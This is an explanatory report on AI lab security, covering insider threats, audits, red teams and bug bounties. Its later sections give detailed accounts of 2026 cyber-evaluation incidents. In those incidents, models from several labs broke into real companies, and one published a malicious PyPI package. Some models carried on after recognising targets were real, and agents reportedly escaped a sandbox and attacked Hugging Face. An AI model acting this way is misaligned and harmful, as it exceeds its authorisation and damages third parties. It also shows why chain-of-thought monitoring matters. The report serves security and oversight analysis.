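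Sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or changing the code that guards them, should require two people. Suppose that 20 people can take such an action, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of becoming a thief or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 18 percent, and the chance that it happens to at least two is under 2 percent. The real gain is smaller, because a thief can persuade an honest colleague to approve a request, and one intrusion may capture several accounts. An assessor can test whether approvers question requests by submitting one with a nonsensical reason.

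Vetting means checking people before they get access and again while they have it. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Regular questions about outside jobs would at least have forced him to lie about his work for two Chinese companies.

Monitoring should catch what vetting misses. The Ding case suggests that an assessor should ask whether an alert on source code leaving the network would also detect the same code in a PDF, whether the system distinguishes the company's own cloud accounts from an employee's private one, and whether anyone compares badge records with login locations. Each of these checks also collects more information about honest staff, so a lab has to decide who may read it and for what purpose.

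Finally, the lab can have a tester act as a thief. It gives the tester an ordinary researcher's laptop and account, tells only a few executives, and asks the tester to get a dummy weights file out of the building or the network. Repeating the exercise with a contractor's account may give quite different results. The useful findings are how far the tester got and how long it took anyone to notice. A tester's failure within two weeks doesn't show that the lab would stop a slower theft like Ding's, which took about eleven months.

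### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Most of that review protects files, but some of a lab's most valuable secrets hardly need to be in a file. RAND's July 2026 report extends its earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

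RAND lists 44 attack vectors, most of which come from its list for weights. Six are specific to know-how: former employees, casual questioning that draws out a secret (elicitation), reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

The size of the weights gives defenders time, but know-how can be stolen quickly because it takes up far less space. At 3,000 characters a page, Ding's 2,000 pages would be about 6 megabytes of plain text. The 13-kilobit-per-second connection that RAND's SL4 cap implies for a one-terabyte model could transmit them in about an hour. A valuable idea can be shorter still. RAND gives the example of the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which someone could reveal in an overheard phone call. RAND found no strong link between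 how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

Researchers also need to share know-how to use it, so it ends up in chat messages, slides and people's heads. A lab can't isolate an idea that dozens of people are trying to improve the way it can isolate model weights, by moving them to a guarded server and giving most staff an interface.

Stolen weights run straight away, while a stolen training recipe needs chips, data and good engineers before it helps with the thief's next models.

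RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. It sets out five levels of protection for insights, which match its five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes and divided networks. At the fourth and fifth, a lab may need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to people outside their own project, so restrictions this strict might reduce the number of new ideas a lab produces. RAND leaves the choice to the lab, and suggests that a lab might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its know-how.

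The levels draw on a fairly small group of experts. Twenty took part in the main exercise in May 2025, ten of them remotely, and RAND combined yes-or-no judgements into five-point scores. The participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, as the top threat. This includes information from employees who say too much at conferences or parties, and it is hard to think of a technical control that would prevent such talk.

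### AI agents as insiders

AI agents can spread know-how too. RAND warns that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted material to an employee who has no permission to see it. This can happen without a stolen password or any intent to harm, because the assistant has wider access than the person using it.

In a lawsuit filed on November 16, 2026, California's attorney general made the more serious allegation that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure as well as other organisations' systems. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) stresses that no court has tested the allegations, and quotes OpenAI's reply that every major lab has identified the same challenge. If the claim about internal systems is right, the definition of an insider already needs the words "or anything"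 to cover AI agents.

Most steps in an insider review also apply to AI agents, with some changes. The assessor needs to know which agents exist and whose credentials they use, which is hard to establish if an agent uses its user's login. Temporary access suits agents well, because an agent can easily request access again when it expires. Two-person approval works only if at least one approver is a person, because two copies of a model may make the same mistake. According to the attorney general, hundreds of agents acted together in the attack on Hugging Face, so a lab can't assume that agents will check one another.

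Labs cannot run a background check on an AI agent, so they have to test its behaviour instead. But they can monitor agents in more depth than they can monitor people. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and staff can read these for signs of an unauthorised plan. OpenAI's researchers used chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack. This kind of monitoring works only while models write down enough of their reasoning, and it would be less effective on models that reason with fewer written steps.

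### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, wanted to preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. They dispute this and believe the company was punishing them for their safety work.

For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company. METR's staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, along with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

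Early reports said the three had allegedly passed secrets to an outside safety organisation. According to the fullest account, the Wall Street Journal article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as the suspected leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. In September OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press, and the three deny sharing any with outsiders.

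OpenAI did not give all three the same reason. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI has said that the access itself was not the problem. If Wang is right about her request, the company had left in place standing access that an insider review should remove.

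OpenAI says it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports the company's claim that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled. It may have good legal reasons for that, but without those details outsiders cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for leaking information or for criticizing the company.

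The episode also resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The earlier case makes suspicion reasonable, but it isn't evidence about what happened in 2026.

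### When talking to an assessor is a leak

A contract with an assessor doesn't authorise every employee to tell the assessor everything. Permission has to cover the recipient, the information and the channel. Korbak had a strong case that Greenblatt was a permitted recipient, since OpenAI had made Korbak METR's contact and Greenblatt was working for METR. His case for using Signal was weak, because OpenAI says it had not approved the app. Whether he had permission to share the information depends on what the messages contained.

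Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they limit the damage if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could have cleared him. An approved channel that keeps a log protects the employee as well as the company, so labs should provide one that is convenient enough for people to use.

Using the wrong app is also a different offence from giving away a secret. If Korbak sent only material that METR was entitled to see, using the wrong app would justify a reprimand, but dismissal looks excessive. If someone revealed an unreleased design, OpenAI had a serious leak to deal with, even if the motive was good.

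Usually an employee can report a danger without giving away a design. An assessor who hears "Our monitoring fails on this model" knows what to investigate, but a competitor would learn very little from it. The three researchers, however, were worried about the designs themselves, because some could make a model's reasoning unreadable. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. RAND's findings support that caution, but the rule may still keep METR from learning what it most needs to know. A few named people could instead brief the assessor on the design in person, under a confidentiality agreement.

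The researchers' letter made a modest request, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. A written rule would also need to say where employees can take complaints about the company itself, since managers can't be the only judges of complaints about them. Twenty House Democrats have asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). In the meantime OpenAI could let an independent lawyer, acceptable to both sides, read the investigation file and say publicly whether it supports the dismissals.

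## Certificates, penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties

Few of the outsiders who check a lab's security need to know about its unreleased designs. Most do one of four standard jobs that all kinds of companies pay for: certification audits, penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties.

An audit provides evidence that staff followed the company's routines. Penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties provide evidence that a particular attack worked or, less usefully, that the people who tried it didn't get in.

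### What an auditor checks

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains that it is an examination by a licensed accountant, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Most people call it a certificate, a term the AICPA dislikes. An examination can cover one to five subjects (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so two companies with the same badge on their websites may have gone through very different checks.

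The company sets the scope of the examination by choosing which system it covers. It then describes the system, lists the controls, and signs a statement that they are good enough for the company to keep its promises to customers. The auditor gives an opinion on that statement, and a "clean" opinion means the auditor agrees. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, the examination generally covers a system that provides a service, not the whole company. Management may also leave out the work of suppliers. A lab that rents its computing power could leave out the cloud company whose machines hold the weights.

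*What is a SOC 2 Audit?*, a guide by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, describes two types of examination. In Type I, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. In Type II, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the lab requires a manager to approve every new account. A Type I auditor checks that the rule and the approval form exist. A Type II auditor also gets a list of the accounts created in the last six months and asks to see the approvals for a sample of them.

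Auditors have to check a sample, which limits what they can find. Suppose the lab created 1,000 accounts, managers skipped the approval for 20, and the auditor looks at 25. There is about a 60 percent chance that the auditor sees none of the 20. If there was only one improper account, made by a thief, the chance of finding it is 2.5 percent. Sampling is therefore a decent way to judge whether a routine works most of the time, but it is unlikely to catch a single dishonest act. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a sample report from a security company, also lists other methods, including reading documents, watching staff work and repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the same result.

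The Type II report contains the system description, management's statement, the auditor's opinion, and the tests with their results. Customers should read the tests first, because an auditor can list several failures there and still give a clean opinion. The conclusions apply only to the period examined, and the report is intended only for customers, regulators and others who know the system well enough.

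Another AICPA examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, would better address weight theft. It normally covers the whole organisation's security programme, and general readers may use the report. Management can narrow its scope too, but a lab would have to exclude its research systems deliberately.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. Unlike SOC 2, it ends in a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* notes. The company again chooses what is covered, which may be the whole organisation or a single office. It lists its risks, decides which to reduce and which to accept, and goes through an annex of 93 controls, giving a reason for each one it leaves out. An auditor from a certification firm checked by an accreditation body reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. The certificate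 lasts three years, with a smaller check in each year between.

Managers decide how much risk to accept, and the auditor mostly checks that they used a consistent method and carried out their decisions. The certificate is about a page long, with a sentence on scope, and the findings stay with the company, so a customer learns much less from it than from a SOC 2 Type II report.

### Breaking in by agreement

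A penetration test begins with a scope, which sets the systems to test, the number of days and the starting point. Testers who start with only the lab's web address may spend most of a two-week test looking for a way in. If they start with an ordinary employee's laptop, they can spend the two weeks on what an intruder would do next. Starting with the laptop is usually more useful for testing defenses against weight theft, since a real attacker with enough time will probably trick somebody into letting them in.

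The lab and the testers then sign rules of engagement. These authorise acts that would otherwise be crimes and set limits, such as bans on phishing staff, launching attacks that might crash the public service, and opening real customer files. They also name someone the testers can call at any hour if a server goes down or they come across a real intruder. An AI lab has to decide in advance what happens if the testers reach the model weights. The easy solution is to plant a dummy file of about the same size for them to take instead.

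During the attack, the testers map the systems, look for out-of-date software and careless permissions, and use each weakness to reach the next machine. Their report ranks the weaknesses by seriousness and gives the steps to reproduce each one. After the lab repairs them, the testers try the same attacks again. A lab that skips this retest has only its own engineers' word that the repairs work. Even with a retest, normally nobody checks whether the repairs introduced new flaws.

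Each finding in the testers' report is solid evidence, because a tester actually did what it describes. A short list of findings may mean that the lab is well defended, or that the testers ran out of time or were told to stay away from the machines an attacker would most want to reach.

A red team goes through the same stages with a different brief. It gets a goal, such as taking a dummy weights file out of the research cluster, and chooses its own route. The scope mostly lists what the team must leave alone. Only a few executives know about the exercise. It can run for months, because an attacker who moves slowly sets off fewer alarms. If the defenders catch the team early, they have done well, but the defences further in are still untested, so sensible rules let the team start again from inside the network.

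Afterwards the two sides compare logs. Managers can see when the team copied the first file and when anybody noticed, which they would not learn from an audit or an ordinary penetration test. The repair is often a new alert rather than a software fix, and the retest is to repeat that step of the attack and see whether the alert goes off.

At AI labs, "red team" often means people who try to make a model misbehave. In the risk assessment section of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic uses the term for tests of deception and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). A lab can do a lot of this testing without anyone trying to steal a file, so a reader who sees "extensive external red teaming" in a lab's document should check which kind it was.

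In a bug bounty, the lab publishes the scope, the rules and a scale of payments, and usually promises not to sue people who keep to the rules. Anyone can then look for flaws. A platform company often receives the submissions, discards duplicates and invalid reports, and passes on the rest. The lab repairs the flaw, pays the finder, and may let them check the repair and write about it. The programme can run indefinitely and attract hundreds of people, including some with unusual specialisms whom no lab would think of hiring. But they can attack only what the public can reach, and months without a serious report might mean only that nobody with enough skill was looking.

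### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company had engaged SpecterOps, a firm that specialises in simulated attacks, to run them continuously across its corporate, cloud and production systems. As described, this is a fairly strong arrangement, because it covers far more than the public website and doesn't end after two weeks. OpenAI gave no results. It added that the two companies were also working on training to improve its models' security skills, so SpecterOps had other business with the client it was testing.

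In the same post OpenAI raised its top bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". The programme runs through the platform Bugcrowd, and OpenAI originally set the lowest reward at $200. The increase should attract better researchers, but mainly those who would have been honest anyway, since a reliable way to steal a leading model's weights would presumably sell for more than $100,000.

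In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for ways of abusing its products that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Spending on this program may do a lot of good, but it isn't evidence of how well the company protects its model weights.

Anthropic runs its bounties through the HackerOne platform. They cover ordinary security vulnerabilities and flaws in its classifiers, the filters that screen what people ask Claude and what it answers. The company says it hires independent assessors to evaluate its security measures and puts the resulting documents in an online Trust Center. It also holds a certificate for ISO 42001, which is easy to confuse with ISO 27001 but sets out how an organisation should manage its AI responsibly. A lab could meet that standard with mediocre protection for its model weights.

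Labs have a fair reason to keep test reports private, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, at least until the repairs are finished. But a lab could still publish the date of its last red-team exercise, the team's goal and starting point, whether the team reached the goal, how long the defenders took to notice, and whether anyone retested the repairs. These details would be of little use to an attacker, and customers would learn more from them than from the name of a testing firm.

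### A clean report at a lab where everyone can copy the weights

A lab could get a clean SOC 2 Type II report without anyone lying, even if each of its 300 researchers could copy the full weights of its best model to any machine in the research cluster, and from there to the internet.

The most likely explanation is the audit's scope. The lab sells access to its models, so it had the auditor examine the system that serves customers, not the research cluster. SOC 2 also measures controls against the company's own commitments, and the lab had promised customers that it would protect their data, but not its own weights.

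Adding the research cluster to the audit might not help much. The lab's stated control could be that only authorised staff may read the weights and that a manager reviews the list every quarter. The auditor picks 25 researchers, finds an approval for each and a signature for each quarter, and concludes that the control worked. That conclusion is correct, because all 300 researchers are authorised. A good auditor could still object to the design, since under the criteria companies should consider giving people only the access their jobs need, but the lab will answer that researchers need the weights for research. If the research cluster is within the boundary, ISO 27001 would at least push the lab to record the danger as a risk, but management could then sign to accept that risk and keep the certificate.

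A penetration test that starts from a researcher's laptop would find the problem within hours, but one limited to the lab's website and customer interface would miss it completely. Even testers who find it might leave it out of the report, because they broke nothing and the system worked as designed, so the lab has to tell them beforehand that copying the weights counts as a finding.

The red team would find the job easy. If each of the 300 researchers has a 1 percent chance of falling for a given phishing message, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one does, and the team needs only one. The team then copies the dummy file, and the lab learns whether anyone noticed. Of the four kinds of work, only red teaming would catch the problem in its usual form, and management would find the result hard to dispute.

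The bug bounty would almost certainly miss it, because outsiders have no research accounts, most programmes forbid tricking employees, and there isn't a bug to report. A bounty hunter might find a flaw in a public server that leads into the research network, but after the lab fixed it, the 300 people would still have their access.

The fix is to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights and to block outgoing traffic, which RAND already asks for at its third security level. A five-figure audit would miss this problem, but a lab's own staff could find it in an afternoon by counting the accounts that can copy the weights.

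### The allegations against Delve

The auditor in that example did the work honestly. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve, whose software helps companies prepare for audits, of selling reports for which nobody had done the work.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that Delve's process generated audit conclusions before the observation period had ended, and marked controls as effective although evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, also reports allegations that minutes of board meetings were invented and that risk assessments arrived already filled in. According to *Delve*, DeepDelver also accused the company of hosting public "trust pages" that list security measures its customers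 never put in place. The best-known number comes from leaked documents. According to Development Corporate, a business website, 99.8 percent of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical boilerplate, including the grammatical mistakes.

Delve denies the accusations, saying that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what DeepDelver calls pre-filled evidence was standard templates. On April 3 its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT. They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context.

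Delve also said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, of a TechCrunch report of April 4. Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped the company by then, a move Kocalar described as parting ways. One customer, the software company LiteLLM, announced after a malware incident that it would re-certify through a competitor with an auditor of its own choosing, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*.

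No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of this, and the central accusation of fraud is unproven. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. The notice was still there in early December 2026.

Templates are normal, and every SOC 2 report shares a good deal of standard wording, so the 99.8 percent figure means little until one knows which passages were identical. Identical wording in the auditor's formal letter would be unremarkable, but identical tests and results would be damning under the profession's own rules. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, a firm whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client has failed to meet professional standards. The shared grammatical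 mistakes are only weak evidence against Delve, because mistakes in a template get copied too.

The defence that auditors are responsible is formally correct, but it is weaker if the company that sells the software also supplies the auditor. Delve had a network of audit firms and could remove the bad ones. An auditor who gets most of their clients through one vendor has an obvious reason not to upset it. The AICPA has warned its members about contracts that give such a vendor control over scope, timing, evidence or the auditor's judgement. Even if the documents were stolen in a cyberattack, as claimed, they can still be genuine, and anyone who complains that the screenshots were cherry-picked more or less admits that they are real.

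The customers DeepDelver names, such as the coding company Lovable, are not frontier labs, but labs are exposed through their suppliers. Anthropic requires vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. This requirement is reasonable, but a rubber-stamped report would satisfy it on paper.

The AICPA's remedy is closer peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. It has told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that they may need to compare several, often about five, from different partners if the timelines look unreasonable. This should catch copied reports from firms in the peer-review programme. It does not directly address people who sign reports without a licence. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, but the AICPA can only refer them to the authorities.

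A lab can protect itself faster by reading its suppliers' reports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, suggests asking what is in scope, when the auditor tested, what has changed since, and who the auditor was. It also treats a vendor as suspicious if its many customers all report zero incidents. If a supplier holds anything important, the lab could phone the auditor and ask what they looked at. An auditor who did the work will have an answer, but may need the supplier's permission to share it.

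### What a passed test shows about a state attacker

Even if the lab fixes its access problem, hires honest auditors and passes every test, it might learn very little about whether a state could steal its weights.

A test measures what the testers could do, so a small team's failure to break in seems little reason to think a state would fail too. Three people working for four weeks put in 12 person-weeks. The draft SL5 standard describes a top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, who over two years would put in 104,000 person-weeks, more than 8,000 times as much. The state can also use its stock of unknown software flaws and do things that no test's rules of engagement would permit, such as bribing an engineer, threatening her family or tampering with a server before delivery.

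Professional testers tend to answer that attackers of every class use an easy way in when there is one. An unknown flaw is worth less once a victim has noticed it, so a state would rather send a phishing email. Each easy route a lab closes stops weaker attackers outright and forces strong ones to use up something valuable or take a risk they would rather avoid.

Made-up numbers help compare the two arguments. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the lab has an easy route to its weights, and that testers would find such a route 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 17 percent. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance of a route through an unknown flaw, which the same testers would find 2 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that this route exists is still above 49 percent.

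The sceptics are right that passing these tests doesn't show a lab is safe from a major state intelligence service, because the testers never examined that. Testing is still useful, because a lab can learn from a failed test about every kind of attacker. If three people can take the weights in four weeks, a state can, and so can a competent criminal gang. Repeated, well-scoped tests are also among the best evidence a lab can have of its security against criminals.

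Finding and exploiting unknown flaws is also becoming less of a state speciality. In July 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI announced its continuous simulated attacks, models escaped from its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The sandbox may have been outside SpecterOps's scope, the flaw may have been newer than the last test, or the testers may have missed it. Whatever the reason, an attacker with a good enough model may soon have some of the capabilities that only governments used to have.

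Labs can learn more about how their defences would hold up against strong attackers by giving testers a head start. RAND in effect recommends this when it advises testing each layer of defence as if the others had already failed. Testers who can't be expected to find an unknown flaw in the login system can start with an administrator's password and see whether the remaining defences keep them away from the weights. This costs the lab almost nothing extra. Such a test still can't imitate an employee whom a foreign service recruited two years ago and who has not yet done anything wrong.

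## Hacking tests run by contractors and the breaches of 2026

Penetration testers and red teams attack a lab's own systems. In a cyber evaluation, the lab's model attacks machines that a tester has set up, so the lab can learn how well the model hacks. In 2026, models from four labs attacked real companies during tests that one contractor, the security firm Irregular, had built.

### How the tests work

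Most of these tests use a format called capture the flag, which human hackers also use for training. A tester sets up a small network, hides secret text (the flag) on one machine, and starts the model on another with a made-up scenario and some hacking tools. The model has to break in and bring back the text by whatever method works. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Scoring is simple because the text is either right or wrong. The tester repeats the exercise many times to see how often the model succeeds.

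According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges. It has since added tests of whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a more elaborate exercise, in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company gain access to a production database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

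A high score is good evidence that a model can carry out this kind of attack, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the test may be broken or the model may have needed more time.

Labs switch off some safeguards for these tests because the filters on a public model would block most of the attack, so the score would measure the filters. A lab also needs to know what someone could do after getting round the filters or stealing the weights. In Anthropic's tests, the filters and the usual misuse monitoring were off, but the models still had their safety training.

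Anthropic says outside partners supply an independent assessment and more varied test environments than it could build alone. Irregular sells both. Before a release, it runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver, which leaves very little time to check the set-up of a complicated network. Because rival labs use the same firm, a mistake in one of its environments can also affect several of them.

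### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's environments. Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic says neither company knew this.

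Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company as real, but it never stopped because of this. In two of them, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

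Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions in its test environment for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the target to install it. To publish, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, and the model tried and failed to get money for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

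The malicious package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose malware scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. That makes the number less alarming, but the model had done nothing to keep ordinary programmers from installing the package.

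An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's application with well-known techniques, but stopped after identifying the company's cloud account as unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The first two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic later said that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. A random sample of 5 percent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

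In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the July search had missed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to quit and couldn't. It then found an outsider's machine on the internet, used a password from a file to take administrator control, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information.

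Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding the known cases is a decent check on the method, but it can't show how many cases of a different kind the method would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sensibly points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that it still took until August to find an incident from January.

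### Did the models believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real companies because they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. On September 9 it partly took this back, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

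Its researchers showed the output of each command in the Mythos 5 run, without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79 percent of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the system as real for about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real and let the model continue. It became more likely to write that the target might be real, but remained about as likely to act against it. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

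So the false prompt only partly explains what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 even less well, because that model recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

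### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

OpenAI (2026) published its account on August 4. Irregular had told the company on July 29 that an OpenAI model, also operating on the false premise that it had no internet access, had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished.

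Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had also changed the victim's internal systems. If it did, the breach was more serious than one that only read data, because someone has to find and reverse the changes.

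Google said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the same overlap of names. In one run, Gemini guessed a password at the real company. In the other runs, it searched the web for the company's name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them.

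Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so Google had known for about seven weeks. Google informed the three companies but did not go public. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the Journal this was because the hacks had caused no harm and Gemini had stopped each time after identifying the systems as real, so Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment.

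Stopping is better than carrying on, but the model had already entered a stranger's system with a guessed password. A few good outcomes also don't show much about how a model usually behaves. Anthropic's research model stopped too, but when the company re-ran it from earlier points in the same attack, it carried on in most of the re-runs. Google would have to run the same experiment to know whether its model would do better.

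### Irregular's own account

In its post-mortem, published on August 14, Irregular focuses on the name its fictional company shared with a real one. The firm normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone. It blames "human oversight" for missing this one and says the real domain was not widely known. The model's instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed there. The real site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could break into it easily. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

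It also explains why nobody spotted them. In a hacking test, ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about nearly everything the model is supposed to do. This makes monitoring difficult when a model may use the internet for some purposes, but it is a poor excuse when the test should have no internet access. Any traffic to a public address is then wrong, whatever it contains, and a simple network rule could have blocked it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the think tank IAPS called preventing such access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

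The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects harsher reactions and notes that Irregular's post never gives a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the post gives no dates, doesn't name anyone responsible for the repairs and contains nothing an outsider could check. He also objected to Irregular's argument that the labs' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and so aren't materially separate incidents. He is right about that, because Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one, and a shared name cannot explain the malicious Python package. One complaint in the article is mistaken, because the post does say that the affected parties had been notified.

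Irregular disabled the test, promised more manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans a white paper on how to run such tests safely. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way of containing them.

It still thinks some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model can do. The argument is reasonable, but it can't justify these incidents, because the access was accidental. Providing access safely is also difficult. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through a single permitted service.

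### A British test with the internet left on

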